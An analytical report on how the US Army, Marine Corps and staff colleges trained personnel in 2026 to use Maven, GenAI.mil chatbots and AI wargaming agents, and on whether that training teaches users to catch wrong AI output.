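In February 2026, two months after Maven had reached about 50,000 users, the Army was still writing its standard course for operators. Staff from the Army's schools and offices at Fort Leavenworth spent a week that month preparing to teach the system. One of those offices, the Mission Command Center of Excellence, was to write the eight-hour course. Mike Clowser, who leads the center's Maven training plan, said the system was "being fielded so fast" that lessons had to follow as quickly as possible (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The Army intended to merge its separate training efforts into a single System Training Plan later.

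Early users received some training, but what soldiers learned depended on where they were serving. *JMRC Trains World-Class OC/Ts* (Mackall, 2026) reported that exercise trainers at Hohenfels, Germany, were learning Maven in January so that they could help visiting units unfamiliar with it. National Guard staff took classes in February.

By June, the center had a standard curriculum, and the operator course took six hours instead of the planned eight. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), a story from DVIDS, the military's own news service, lists the courses, 70 tutorial videos, and an AI chatbot that answers questions about procedures.

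| Course | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Leader Overview | 2 hours | Classified |
| Basic Operators | 6 hours | Maps and layers of data |
| Basic Builders | 40 hours | Turning raw data into dashboards and applications with little or no programming |
| Advanced Builders | 10 days | Automated data feeds, custom data models and AI tools |

The advanced course was still in development in June, and its students finished a two-week class on 24 July. They learned to connect language models to operational data so that staff could search it by asking questions, according to EIN Presswire's *Advance Builder Course boosts Soldiers’ data skills, strengthens operational readiness* (2026). Students liked this part best because it cut searches from hours to seconds. The Army's account mentions no exercise on checking how often the answers were wrong, although a press story may omit much of what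 the class covered.

The 10th Mountain Division's data team wrote the five-day basic builder course because the division needed more builders than the Army's schools could produce. The team taught 33 people in the first class and aims to train more than 200 in a year, according to EIN Presswire's *Building the Builders*. Officials at Fort Leavenworth adopted the course, and in May they taught it to instructors from 11 Army training centres. One of those instructors said commanders were asking for data skills that many soldiers lacked, as DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) reported.

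Builders matter to oversight because other people rely on what they make. The division's students produced a medical map, a drone tracker and a targeting dashboard connected to intelligence feeds. If a builder joins two tables incorrectly or leaves out the date of a report, every officer who opens the dashboard gets the same error, and after a six-hour operator course, they have little chance of tracing it.

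### The 166th Regional Support Group

Training can come late, as it did for the 166th Regional Support Group, an Army Reserve headquarters in Puerto Rico. The unit had an exercise from 7 to 14 June 2026 and a deployment ahead. It was moving to Maven from an older system that displayed fixed positions and ran on its own servers. Its commander, Col. Laura Miller, said the unit had no immediate access to Maven, so the training had to be accelerated.

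Instructors from Fort Leavenworth taught twelve soldiers from 1 to 6 June, finishing the day before the exercise began. They gave the operator course and the basic builder course, which together took 46 hours. The instructors also helped the unit design a dashboard for its drills, using simulated data, and copied the Maven products of the group the 166th was going to replace. The unit put an information systems officer in charge of maintaining them.

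DVIDS presents this as a success that put the unit months ahead of schedule, and in some ways it was one. The soldiers could use what they had learned in an exercise the next day, which is better than going months without practice after a course. Copying a working dashboard also saves time and avoids beginners' mistakes, but it carries over choices that the new staff did not make. The outgoing staff may have hidden a category of reports because it cluttered the map, or learned to ignore an unreliable feed, and the new staff could not tell why from the copied screen. Clowser, whose office ran the training, wrote the story, which includes no test results or errors from the exercise.

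### The training load

Maven gained about 50,000 users between January and September 2026. The basic operator course takes six hours, so training all of them would take 300,000 hours of student time. In classes of twelve, like the one in Puerto Rico, it would take about 4,200 classes.

The teaching required is fairly small for an organisation of this size. With one instructor per class, 4,200 six-hour classes take about 25,000 hours of teaching. An instructor who taught four classes a week for 40 weeks could cover 160 in a year, so about 26 instructors could teach all the new users in that time. Doubling the course to twelve hours, with the second half spent on catching errors, would take about 52 instructors and another 300,000 hours of the students' time. The students' time is the larger burden, because units have to release people who are already busy.

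This estimate does not account for users from other services, which may teach Maven differently, or for users who had lessons before the standard course existed. The increase also does not include turnover, since a person who replaces a departing user is a new student but does not add to the total. And when 50,000 people were using Maven in January, the Army had not yet written the standard course. The share of Maven's users who have taken any course is not public, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the six-hour course is the normal preparation or only a minority take it.

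### What the lessons cover

The published description of the Army's operator course mentions maps and data layers, but not old data, AI mistakes, or when to refuse a recommendation. These topics may still come up in class.

A set of draft documents from March 2026 gives far more detail. They bear the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), the Army's headquarters in Wiesbaden, but they are on a non-government website, their authorship is unconfirmed, and every page is labeled "unofficial". They show how somebody who knew the software well thought a one-day course should work, but they cannot show what instructors taught.

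USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus* (2026) devotes most of its eight-hour day to the interface. Trainees spend an hour on what Maven is for, then learn to log in, filter tables, submit forms, build a chart and export data. The AI tools get 45 minutes, or 30 in the accompanying *Lesson Plans* (2026). The content of that half hour is sensible. The instructor explains that a language model's output can sound confident yet include things that are not in the data, and that it is a mistake to brief its summary to a senior officer without reading the source documents. Trainees then consider what to do when AI output lists four units as having equipment in poor condition, and the right answer is to open the equipment records and count.

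The final test does not cover this skill. The six tasks listed in the syllabus include filtering a dashboard, exporting a file and stating who may see a set of data. Trainees also have to find the time of the last update, which helps them avoid relying on old data. But no task gives them a wrong answer from the AI to reject, and according to a note in the syllabus, the exercise "tests interface use, not trusting the AI output". The lesson plans say the final exercise will include a question on the limits of AI, but their list of tasks does not contain one. The test rewards following set procedures, as did the Patriot training that Hawley criticised.

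The opening lesson and the user manual contradict each other about how current Maven's data is. In the lesson, the instructor tells trainees that the data is live and "always current". According to the manual, USAREUR-AF's *TM-10* (2026), a dashboard shows the data from the last time the software processed it, which may be hours ago. The manual gives useful rules for handling old or conflicting data. If the data is more than twice as old as the normal update interval, users should report the problem and not base operational decisions on it. If Maven's value differs from another source's, they should record both and stop treating Maven's as authoritative. When a decision cannot wait, they should tell the commander about the uncertainty. Trainees are more likely to remember the instructor's claim than these rules, which are in the manual's fifth chapter.

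The manual also gives a good example of rejecting part of a recommendation. An alert reports that 14 soldiers in a unit cannot deploy. A sergeant opens all 14 records, finds that two are out of date, reports the errors and uses the other 12. The same steps would work for a list of suspected targets, although checking a building takes longer than checking a medical record. However, they work only after an alert has appeared. The manual acknowledges that the software may miss a real problem and asks users to report such cases, but the alert procedure gives them no way to notice one, so it protects against errors of commission much better than against errors of omission.

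According to USAREUR-AF's *Skill Level 1 Maven User Manual* (2026), soldiers learn to use Maven's targeting tool in specialist courses for intelligence and artillery staff, after three earlier courses totaling eleven days. This order is sensible because choosing targets requires more preparation than reading a maintenance chart. The Army's standard curriculum of June has no separate targeting course, so the specialists' own schools or units would have to provide that instruction.

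Testing whether trainees can reject bad advice would take little extra work, because the syllabus already requires the instructor to set up a demonstration query for the AI lesson before class. The instructor could set up one whose answer contradicts the records, ask the trainees to brief the result, and count how many notice the contradiction. Repeating this across classes would give the Army an estimate of *b*, the chance that a newly trained user accepts wrong advice. The Army does not seem to have such an estimate for Maven.

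### How accurate the recognition is

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures predate the versions in use in 2026, and recognition may have improved considerably since. They also cover only object recognition in imagery, and don't measure how often the language model summarises a report wrongly.

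If the 2024 figures still held, an officer would have to be quite sceptical of Maven to match an analyst working alone, who would err in 16% of cases. Under the earlier formula, when Maven is right 60% of the time (*a* = 60%), an officer who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones could accept at most about a third of its wrong answers and still match that analyst. In bad weather, when *a* is 30%, an officer with the same habits would err in about 24% of cases. The formula is optimistic here too, because it assumes that an officer who rejects a wrong label always finds the right one.

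But a recognition system can be less accurate than an analyst and still be very useful, because analysts cannot look at everything. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images show a missile launcher, and that analysts have time to study 500. If they choose at random, they will open about five images with a launcher and recognise four. If the software flags 500 images, including 60 of the 100 with launchers, and the analysts study only those, they will recognise about 50, more than ten times as many. (The software's 60% detection rate and the analysts' 84% are loosely based on the Pentagon's figures, and the other numbers are invented.) However, the analysts never open the 40 images with launchers that the software missed, and after a productive day they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that they had found nearly all the launchers.

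A confidence score may not help operators judge whether a system is right. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting AI, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said it had been trained on the wrong data. Operators who have learned what a confidence score means, but have never compared scores with results, could be misled more easily than people who ignore the scores. A course could include recent accuracy figures for the region, season and type of object that trainees will deal with, and update them when the software changes. Classified lessons may already include such figures.

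### The argument for learning by use

Officers who want to field Maven quickly have a serious case, because the enemy will not wait. In the Moroccan exercise, Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years ago took three minutes. Gen. Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, admitted that the military was "working to keep up" with the technology but argued that refusing it would put the country at a disadvantage, because its adversaries will use it.

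Using Maven also improves both the software and the teaching. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that operational units take the process they are given and rebuild it to make it better. The 10th Mountain Division's course, for example, was written by people who already needed Maven, and Fort Leavenworth then spread it across the Army. If the Army had waited for a finished curriculum, it would have known less about what to teach. Regular use also maintains skills, as when Marines have to file reports through Maven. Another of the unofficial drafts, USAREUR-AF's *MTP-MSS* (2026), warns that proficiency declines within six months without practice or refresher training.

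Learning by use depends on users finding out when they were wrong, which they often do in reporting and logistics. If a dashboard shows the wrong number of working trucks, the battalion that owns them will complain, and the staff officer will trust that dashboard a little less. In targeting, users may never find out about their mistakes. There is therefore a good case for most of Maven's 100,000 users to learn on the job, but not for the smaller number whose approval leads to a strike.

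Exercises can supply some of the missing feedback. Trainers at a site such as Hohenfels know where the opposing force is, and since January they have also been learning Maven. A unit could practise at full speed without anyone getting hurt, and the trainers could show its staff the same day which detections were false and which vehicles the software missed.

The three-minute decision time is one officer's estimate from one drill, and it measures speed, not accuracy. But if Maven does save two hours, an officer could spend ten more minutes verifying the target and still decide far sooner than before. Whether officers take that extra time depends partly on whether commanders praise them for verifying or for deciding in three minutes.

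## GenAI.mil and the basic AI course for all ranks

GenAI.mil is a Pentagon website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, which they seem to use mostly for paperwork. It has about twenty times as many users as Maven. Graham (2026) reported the latest count in September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The training that followed is short, and the longest course that is compulsory across a whole service lasts 45 minutes.

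### The platform and its rules

GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025, when a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), people in one Army office wondered whether the pop-up was a hack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent a memo telling everyone to log in, learn the tool and start using it immediately, adding that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

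At first GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company, joined the site on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused.

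Users may enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) bars Marines from entering classified information, health records or data that identify a person. It also warns that the tools can produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete answers, and makes users responsible for checking them.

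The rule on personal data is awkward to follow because much of a headquarters' paperwork is about people. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania captain, Andrew Ward, who uses GenAI.mil to summarise personnel files before promotions and assignments. The Marine order does not bind the Guard, whose rules may differ, but a Marine who did the same would probably violate the order.

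A list of banned inputs also doesn't address the subtler risk that a chatbot's answer may be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave MeriTalk the example of somebody asking a chatbot which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The chatbot in his example has access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, all properly protected.

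Users need some instruction on the platform's default settings, such as web search, which an instructor could explain in a minute. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning confident false statements. A defence official told DefenseScoop that drawing on web material by default was "catastrophic for accuracy", and that the average user would not know to turn it off. Both could be right, because web search probably helps with questions about public facts but can do harm when a staff officer needs the current text of a regulation and the chatbot mixes in an old version from the web.

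In March 2026 Google announced Agent Designer, which lets users build custom assistants, called agents, with little or no programming (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that personnel had built 100,000 agents by April. Many were probably simple. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who designs military training, described an agent that wrote a news brief every morning but could not email it. At that time, agents could use only public sources and uploaded files.

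Even a simple agent can spread its builder's mistakes, as a Maven dashboard can. At a July workshop at Tinker Air Force Base, instructors showed how to build an agent that uses the Air Force's dress regulations to answer questions. In *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, Highland looked forward to everyone across the force getting the same answer. But if the builder uploaded an out-of-date regulation, squadrons would all get the same outdated answer and could no longer catch the error by comparing notes.

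### How many people use it

The best-known figures on the growth of AI use at the Pentagon come from its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. At the Hudson Institute on 12 June 2026, he said that 80,000 of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI in December 2025 and that 1.5 million were now using it "every day" (transcript, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026).

Both numbers are less reliable than they sound. A month earlier, according to National Guard Magazine, Michael had said the 80,000 figure was from before he took the job, nearly a year before. The 1.5 million looks like a count of everyone who had ever used the site. A Pentagon announcement from June put that total at over 1.6 million, with "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. Even 100 million prompts would be only about 60 per person over half a year, which is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million daily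 users. Graham's September figure is more useful because it covers a single week. It is also higher than the total of 1.7 million users that *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported three weeks earlier, so the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have brought in many new people.

These counts don't show how many users are officers, or how many use the site for anything riskier than writing job descriptions. Michael said the platform was for "the average employee" and not for "the warfighters in Central Command", but the boundary is less clear in practice. Collins lists risk assessments for operational planning among Gemini's uses, and troops asked DefenseScoop whether they should use it for rifle-range safety worksheets or weather analyses for drone flights. A chatbot that recommends whether to fly a drone is a decision-support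 system, even if its owner considers it office software.

Michael also said that 50,000 people had taken an hour-long training session with Google and that others were on a waiting list. An earlier count in Dataconomy was 26,000. The 50,000 are about 3% of the users he claimed, but others may have used the site's self-help pages or taken a course in their unit, so the share with some training is probably higher. Google was also teaching people to use its own product, so it had a reason to emphasize Gemini's strengths, although the instructors at Tinker did tell their students that they remained accountable for verifying its answers.

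### The Marine Corps order

On 8 May 2026, the Marine Corps made a basic AI course compulsory through MARADMIN 214/26, an administrative message to the whole service. *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine, officer or enlisted, to finish the course by 31 December 2026. Later recruits have a year from the end of their entry-level training. The course is online, takes about 45 minutes, and Marines take it only once.

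The course covers basic concepts, practical applications and examples of AI supporting decisions, and emphasizes "awareness rather than technical expertise". A spokesman told Marine Corps Times that it also covers responsible use, through interviews with experts on policy and operations (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026). Task & Purpose (2026) could not immediately find out what the experts say in the interviews.

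The order's stated goal is for Marines to finish with an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and so work faster. The course could meet that goal without making any Marine better at spotting false answers.

The order does not mention a test. It requires only that each Marine's training record show completion, so that units can track it. The Marine Corps apparently has not published how many Marines have finished, and even a 100% completion rate would not measure what they learned.

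The links to GenAI.mil in the practical exercise work only on a government computer with an identity-card reader, so Marines who take the course on their own phone or laptop may use a commercial chatbot instead. This is convenient for reservists, who may not often use a government computer. But it means some Marines will do their first official AI exercise on the kind of public tool they must not use for sensitive work. One official had already told DefenseScoop of concern about troops putting military data into public models.

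It would be as easy to test Marines with a planted error in this course as in a Maven class. Rugge and Schaeffer report in *A first look at GenAI.mil* that the Corps' online learning system serves more than 250,000 Marines. At the end of the course, the Corps could show 1,000 of them, chosen at random, a page of a regulation and a chatbot's summary of it with one false sentence. The share who approved the summary would estimate the share of the whole force who would do so, to within about three percentage points.

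More demanding courses may follow, since the order promises intermediate and advanced versions in fiscal 2027. Maj. Christopher Clark, the Marines' AI lead, said that people at a 350-person workshop in March had repeatedly named training as a main need, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps' inaugural agentic and genAI workshop spotlighted need for training* (2026). In July, Clark told a MeriTalk event that some Marines "just jump in" while others are very hesitant, and that training was the key to wider adoption. That makes sense for the hesitant Marines, but those who already use chatbots eagerly and trust the output need a different lesson, because a short course that builds confidence could worsen their over-reliance.

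### Longer courses and help in person

The National Guard Bureau leaves AI training to the states, and some offer much more than 45 minutes of it. In Pennsylvania, Kelly Ihme, an Air National Guard lieutenant colonel who also teaches at the Army War College, runs an introductory course called AI 101. It explains what a chatbot is ("really, really good predictive math") and how to write prompts. A two-day sequel, AI 201, teaches seven skills as questions that users should ask themselves. For one of these, task delegation, students divide a job into parts and decide which, if any, AI should do. A sergeant major who took the February class said people need to know how to do a task before they use AI for it (Smith, 2026, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*).

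This is the most useful lesson in any of these courses for catching false answers, because a plausible mistake looks wrong only to someone who knows the subject or checks the source. But checking takes time. Ward used to spend three hours on 20 personnel files, or nine minutes each, and the chatbot summarises all of them in about five minutes. Ward says users have to double-check its work. If one of the 20 summaries were bad, reading five of the files in full would take him 45 minutes and give him a one in four chance of finding it. Reading all 20 would use up the time he had saved. He could instead ask for a page number beside every claim and look up each one, which would expose an invented award but not a real one that the chatbot had left out.

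Two days is enough time to practise such checks on real paperwork, but Smith's account does not describe an exercise like this. It includes students' comments but no test results.

Michigan's course ran for three days in January at Camp Grayling. More than 40 leaders attended (Breen, 2026, *Michigan National Guard Trains Senior Leaders to Harness Artificial Intelligence*). They learned some history, why vague prompts get poor results, and how systems that require human oversight differ from fully automated ones. The hands-on work came on the third day, which National Guard Magazine says was for junior officers and experienced sergeants. The senior leaders, who will decide how their units use AI, mostly learned theory.

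One Michigan instructor compared AI to a calculator, which makes an engineer faster without taking the engineer's job. The comparison probably reassured some people, but it is a poor guide to checking AI output because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can make mistakes even when its input is right, for example by misreporting a document.

The Pentagon also sends teachers to units. In May it announced the GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot whose experts work alongside soldiers and build tools for their jobs (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Capt. Ryan Hetrick, one of its two leaders, told a conference in November that the team had built an agent in a tent with the 101st Airborne Division that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The officers there were well placed to catch errors because they knew what a correct result looked like. The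 task force then relies on trained "champions" to take such tools to other units, where people may know less about how the tools work and where they fail.

| Instruction | Length | Students | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's online session | 1 hour | 50,000 by June 2026 | Attendance and a waiting list |
| Marine Corps basic course | 45 minutes | All Marines | None; units record completion |
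| AI 201, Pennsylvania | 2 days | Guard soldiers and civilian staff | Students' comments |
| Leader course, Michigan | 3 days | More than 40 leaders | Attendance |
| GenAI.mil Task Force | Varies | Operational units | Hours saved |

Nobody in the table has published a measurement of what students learned. Forty-five minutes is probably enough to teach people that chatbots invent things and which data to keep out of them, although only a quiz would show whether they remembered. Learning to detect a plausible false answer takes longer. Students would have to work through documents like the ones they handle every day, with errors that an instructor plants and then reveals. A 45-minute course has time for perhaps one or two such documents, compared with dozens in a two-day course.

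### Access as a form of training

Some of GenAI.mil's intended users thought the Pentagon should have trained them before releasing the platform. The launch announcement promised free training, but nine days later DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until somebody explained which tasks it was for. A reservist complained that users had to find the instructions themselves.

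When the interviewer at the Hudson Institute asked about hallucinations, Michael mentioned the Google sessions and compared the rules to those for a web browser. He had already argued that staff knew from their private lives what chatbots could do, so the department "just put it in front of them". One infantry corporal's experience gives this some support. He had previously used only commercial chatbots, but he told DefenseScoop that he had drafted whole sets of procedures for his company on GenAI.mil, and he already knew to proofread and fact-check the results. He also knew the company's work, which may have helped him more than a course would. The browser comparison is less convincing, because it suits rules about what people may look up or type in, but a web page has an address that readers can judge, while a chatbot may blend several sources into one answer.

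As with Maven, people learn from using the platform, but mainly about faults they can see. In January, Rugge and Schaeffer complained that analysts had to upload the same files again for every query. By May, Schaeffer was reporting that the site often failed to produce documents, could not make a downloadable spreadsheet and remembered nothing from earlier chats. Users notice such problems at once and find ways around them without a teacher, but they may never notice a false date in a well-formatted memo.

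Since August, GenAI.mil users have been able to put the same question to three chatbots. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes this as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". The extra opinions help less if the chatbots make mistakes for the same reasons. Suppose each chatbot answers 10% of questions wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong on only one question in 1,000. But if half of each chatbot's mistakes had a shared cause, such as an old regulation that the user had uploaded to all three, they would all be wrong on about 50 in 1,000. Officers who want a second opinion should therefore check any document they uploaded as well as ask another chatbot.

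## AI in staff college and war college teaching

Staff college courses last most of a year, which leaves time for the long practice that a 45-minute online course leaves out. Instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, have used some of that time to bring AI into wargames, in which a staff plays its plan against an enemy, turn by turn, to find where the plan fails.

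### The wargame of 12 November 2025

In Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, instructors Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce and four students describe a wargame played by 32 students in two staff groups, including officers from partner countries. The students played the headquarters of a joint task force that had to reopen sea routes in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy armed with long-range missiles. They had already spent three days working out courses of action. Students normally test these with maps, dice and hand calculation, but these two groups used an AI agent to work out the results of each turn.

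According to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, a few students and instructors built the agent in a little over a week, at no extra cost, on Vantage, a data platform the Army already had. They gave it the exercise scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy, and tables of how likely a missile was to destroy its target. The agent could handle 128,000 tokens at a time, which is roughly 95,000 words of English, or one long book. (A token is a word or part of a word. Hauck calls them "data points", which seems to be a misunderstanding.) The software also looked up passages as it needed them. When a session exceeded the limit, officers had to use a prepared prompt to explain the situation to the agent again.

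Language models are poor at reading maps, so the team laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map and referred to places by square. Students typed their orders into a spreadsheet in which every row began with the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. They had two hours of instruction in writing prompts and overriding the agent, and their instructors had taken a course the week before.

In each turn, the staff sections entered their units' actions in rows, and an operator sent the rows to the agent with a short prompt. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on the enemy's reaction and the results. The students then met for 60 to 90 seconds, asked follow-up questions, corrected what looked wrong and began the next turn. Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The table pairs the agent's main outputs with ways to check them. The first two checks come from the game, and the others are suggestions.

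| Output | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Battle damage | An average of 25% of friendly surface ships lost per engagement | Work it out again from the missile tables |
| Positions | New grid squares for each unit | Confirm that no supply unit moved without an order |
| Supplies | Fuel at 30% of capacity | Multiply daily use by the days elapsed |
| Intelligence | A newly found enemy unit, with a confidence range | Ask which sensor could have found it |
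| Questions the commander needs answered | Where is the enemy's reserve? | Ask which decision the answer would change |

Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so one officer would need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. Sixteen officers can divide the text among themselves, and some will have started reading before the meeting. But 90 seconds is only long enough to discuss errors that somebody has already noticed.

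Several of the errors they caught favoured their own side. For example, the agent underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. The tables gave a missile between a 10% and a 38% chance of destroying its target. At 10%, if each missile succeeds or fails independently, a salvo of eight has a 57% chance of at least one kill, compared with 34% for a salvo of four. An officer who knows how many launchers the enemy has can see that a salvo is too small, but could easily miss one wrong number among the 100 to 200 that the agent produced each turn.

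On the sixth turn the agent warned that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the supply planners had missed. Advice like this suits a busy staff because a shortage is hard to find among dozens of supply routes but easy to confirm with arithmetic once someone points it out.

### What more turns can and cannot show

Hauck describes nine turns as a fivefold increase over the roughly two that a dice game allows in a day. Williams, Joyce and their students report that the two AI groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while other teams working by hand each finished one or two. If the AI groups played separately, each finished four or five turns and was two to five times as fast as a team working by hand.

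They also write that simulating each turn hundreds of times made the nine turns equal to 900. Repeating a turn shows how much luck affects the result, but every repetition uses the same plan, enemy and missile tables, so any overestimate of a missile's performance in the tables would affect all 900.

Playing more turns is not evidence of better judgement, because a staff can play quickly and learn only what works under the agent's assumptions. The AI groups reportedly found 40% more risks and alternative plans than the groups working by hand, but Williams and his colleagues do not say how they counted these, and a group that plays more turns will meet more risks anyway. They also report that senior observers thought the plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but do not say whether the observers knew which groups had used AI.

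A fair comparison would randomly assign groups to the two methods and give them all the same scenario and the same amount of time. Graders would mark the plans without knowing which method produced them, and a human opposing team would then play against each plan. Some groups could play nine turns by hand over several days, to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the agent.

Instructors could also plant errors in the information they gave each group. With ten groups per method and ten errors per group, each method would offer 100 chances to catch an error. If groups using one method caught 60 and groups using the other caught 40, the difference would probably not be due to luck, unless a few groups had missed nearly everything. Finally, all the students would plan a new operation by hand. If the AI groups did worse, that would suggest their extra turns had left them less able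 to plan without AI.

### Two other Leavenworth exercises

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and two students, describes another wargame, in which the staff doubted the agent and then changed their minds. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. In the agent's result, the friendly force was left at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought was too good to be true. When asked why, the agent cited air support and artillery at full effect, both of which the planners had assumed, without noticing, would be weak.

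When they reran the turn, friendly strength fell to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support and 55% with both weak. Weist and the students concluded that the agent's logic had been sound. The reruns do show that its answers changed in sensible directions, and the staff learned something about their own plan. But every figure came from the same model, so the reruns cannot show that 75% was right. The staff had no outside source, such as results from a field exercise, to check it against, so the objection they dropped may have been correct.

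The same team found that when they described every friendly action in detail, the results kept favouring the friendly side. A second agent, which received only the main effort and key tasks, gave results that they considered more realistic. An officer who writes a longer prompt to be careful may therefore get a more optimistic answer.

Weist also ran a two-week exercise in which 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and an agent helped play the corps headquarters above them. One medical officer with no targeting expertise handled the corps's side. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), intelligence and executive summaries had rarely passed three pages in earlier years but now averaged 20. The faculty fed the agent's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was forecasting enemy movements five days ahead. Weist warns that such exercises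 can encourage automation bias and produce long but shallow work.

Two weeks of using an agent this way could also teach a staff to accept damage reports without checking them. In the exercise, the agent's reports helped determine what had been destroyed, so the students had little reason to question them. In a real war, a report that a strike destroyed a rocket launcher can be false. Instructors could avoid the problem by making some of the agent's reports false and leaving evidence that would expose them.

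### Lessons written by students

The School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth educates mid-career officers as planners. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes a three-day AI module that the school ran in late July 2025, with ten and a half hours of class time. Its three lessons covered theory, ethics, using AI tools and leading units that have them. Students spent several hours using chatbots such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage. Six students from the previous class had written the module with help from two teachers, and the faculty adopted it almost unchanged.

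The school seems to have published no evaluation beyond students' comments. Maj. Stuart Allgood, an armour officer, said that after the second day he could use tools he had never heard of before. Maj. Callum Knight, a British intelligence officer, said he now saw AI as "an imperative". These comments suggest that the module made officers keener to use AI, but they cannot show whether anyone became better at rejecting its mistakes. The school could measure that by giving a planted-error test to half of the next class before the module and to the other half afterwards.

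The staff college's AI Basics elective is much longer, at 48 hours. According to the U.S. Army, 130 students took it in spring 2026, and nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of AI in operations. Each student built an AI agent for use in a future job. This probably prepares them to question an agent's answers, because they see how much those answers depend on a few documents and a page of instructions. Some of the elective's first lessons will move into the core course that every student takes.

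### Joint policy and the teachers

The policy governing joint education, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 1800.01G* (April 2024), was issued twenty months before GenAI.mil opened. It follows outcomes-based military education, in which a school decides what its graduates should be able to do and then assesses whether they can. Colleges that award master's degrees also need civilian accreditation. A college could teach officers to check AI output without waiting for a new policy. It could adopt "rejects AI output that the evidence does not support" as an outcome, and would then have to test whether its graduates can do this.

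The military's own schools may also have to teach more of its senior officers. In February 2026 Hegseth ordered an end to some graduate fellowships for these officers, including programmes at Harvard, from the 2026–27 academic year, according to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (2026).

Many teachers are learning about AI alongside their students, and some at Leavenworth are learning from their students. The Naval War College held a conference in July 2026 at which faculty taught one another. It was planned as a small gathering, but 15 people volunteered to present and 265 registered, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses* (2026).

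Some teachers already use AI to prepare lessons. Cupp (2025), a professor at the staff college, used it to write reading summaries and exercise scenarios for a course on military logistics inside the United States. Cupp found that it helped instructors deliver more content and made the course easier to update. This doesn't show that students learned more, since extra content also takes time to absorb.

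Another Leavenworth project could give teachers practice in checking AI recommendations. Soldiers there built Athena, an AI assistant that recommends grades. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that teachers question hundreds of these recommendations before anyone expects a commander to question an AI's choice of target. Grading is a sensible place to start, because a teacher can mark an essay before seeing Athena's grade and then consider any difference. But essays have no single correct grade, so teachers would learn where Athena's grades differ from theirs, which doesn't always mean that Athena is wrong.

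### Rules on written work

Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets students use AI in any setting unless an instructor restricts it. Instructors may restrict it only in exceptional cases, and must explain in writing which intellectual or warfighting skill the restriction builds. They have more freedom to ban AI in exams, to measure what a student knows. Students must cite text they borrow from AI and disclose other uses, and the university treats concealment as plagiarism.

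Students may use AI to refine their own work but not to replace their "foundational analysis". An instructor cannot tell from a finished essay whether a student has followed this rule. A student who asks a chatbot for five arguments, picks the best and writes it up has done some of the analysis, but only a record of the exchange would show how much. If students handed in that record, instructors could also see whether the students had ever rejected the chatbot's answers.

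Students can freely upload government publications, including military doctrine, to AI tools, but the licences for most of the university's journal databases may forbid this. Essays written with AI could therefore lean towards official doctrine.

### Planning first without the tool

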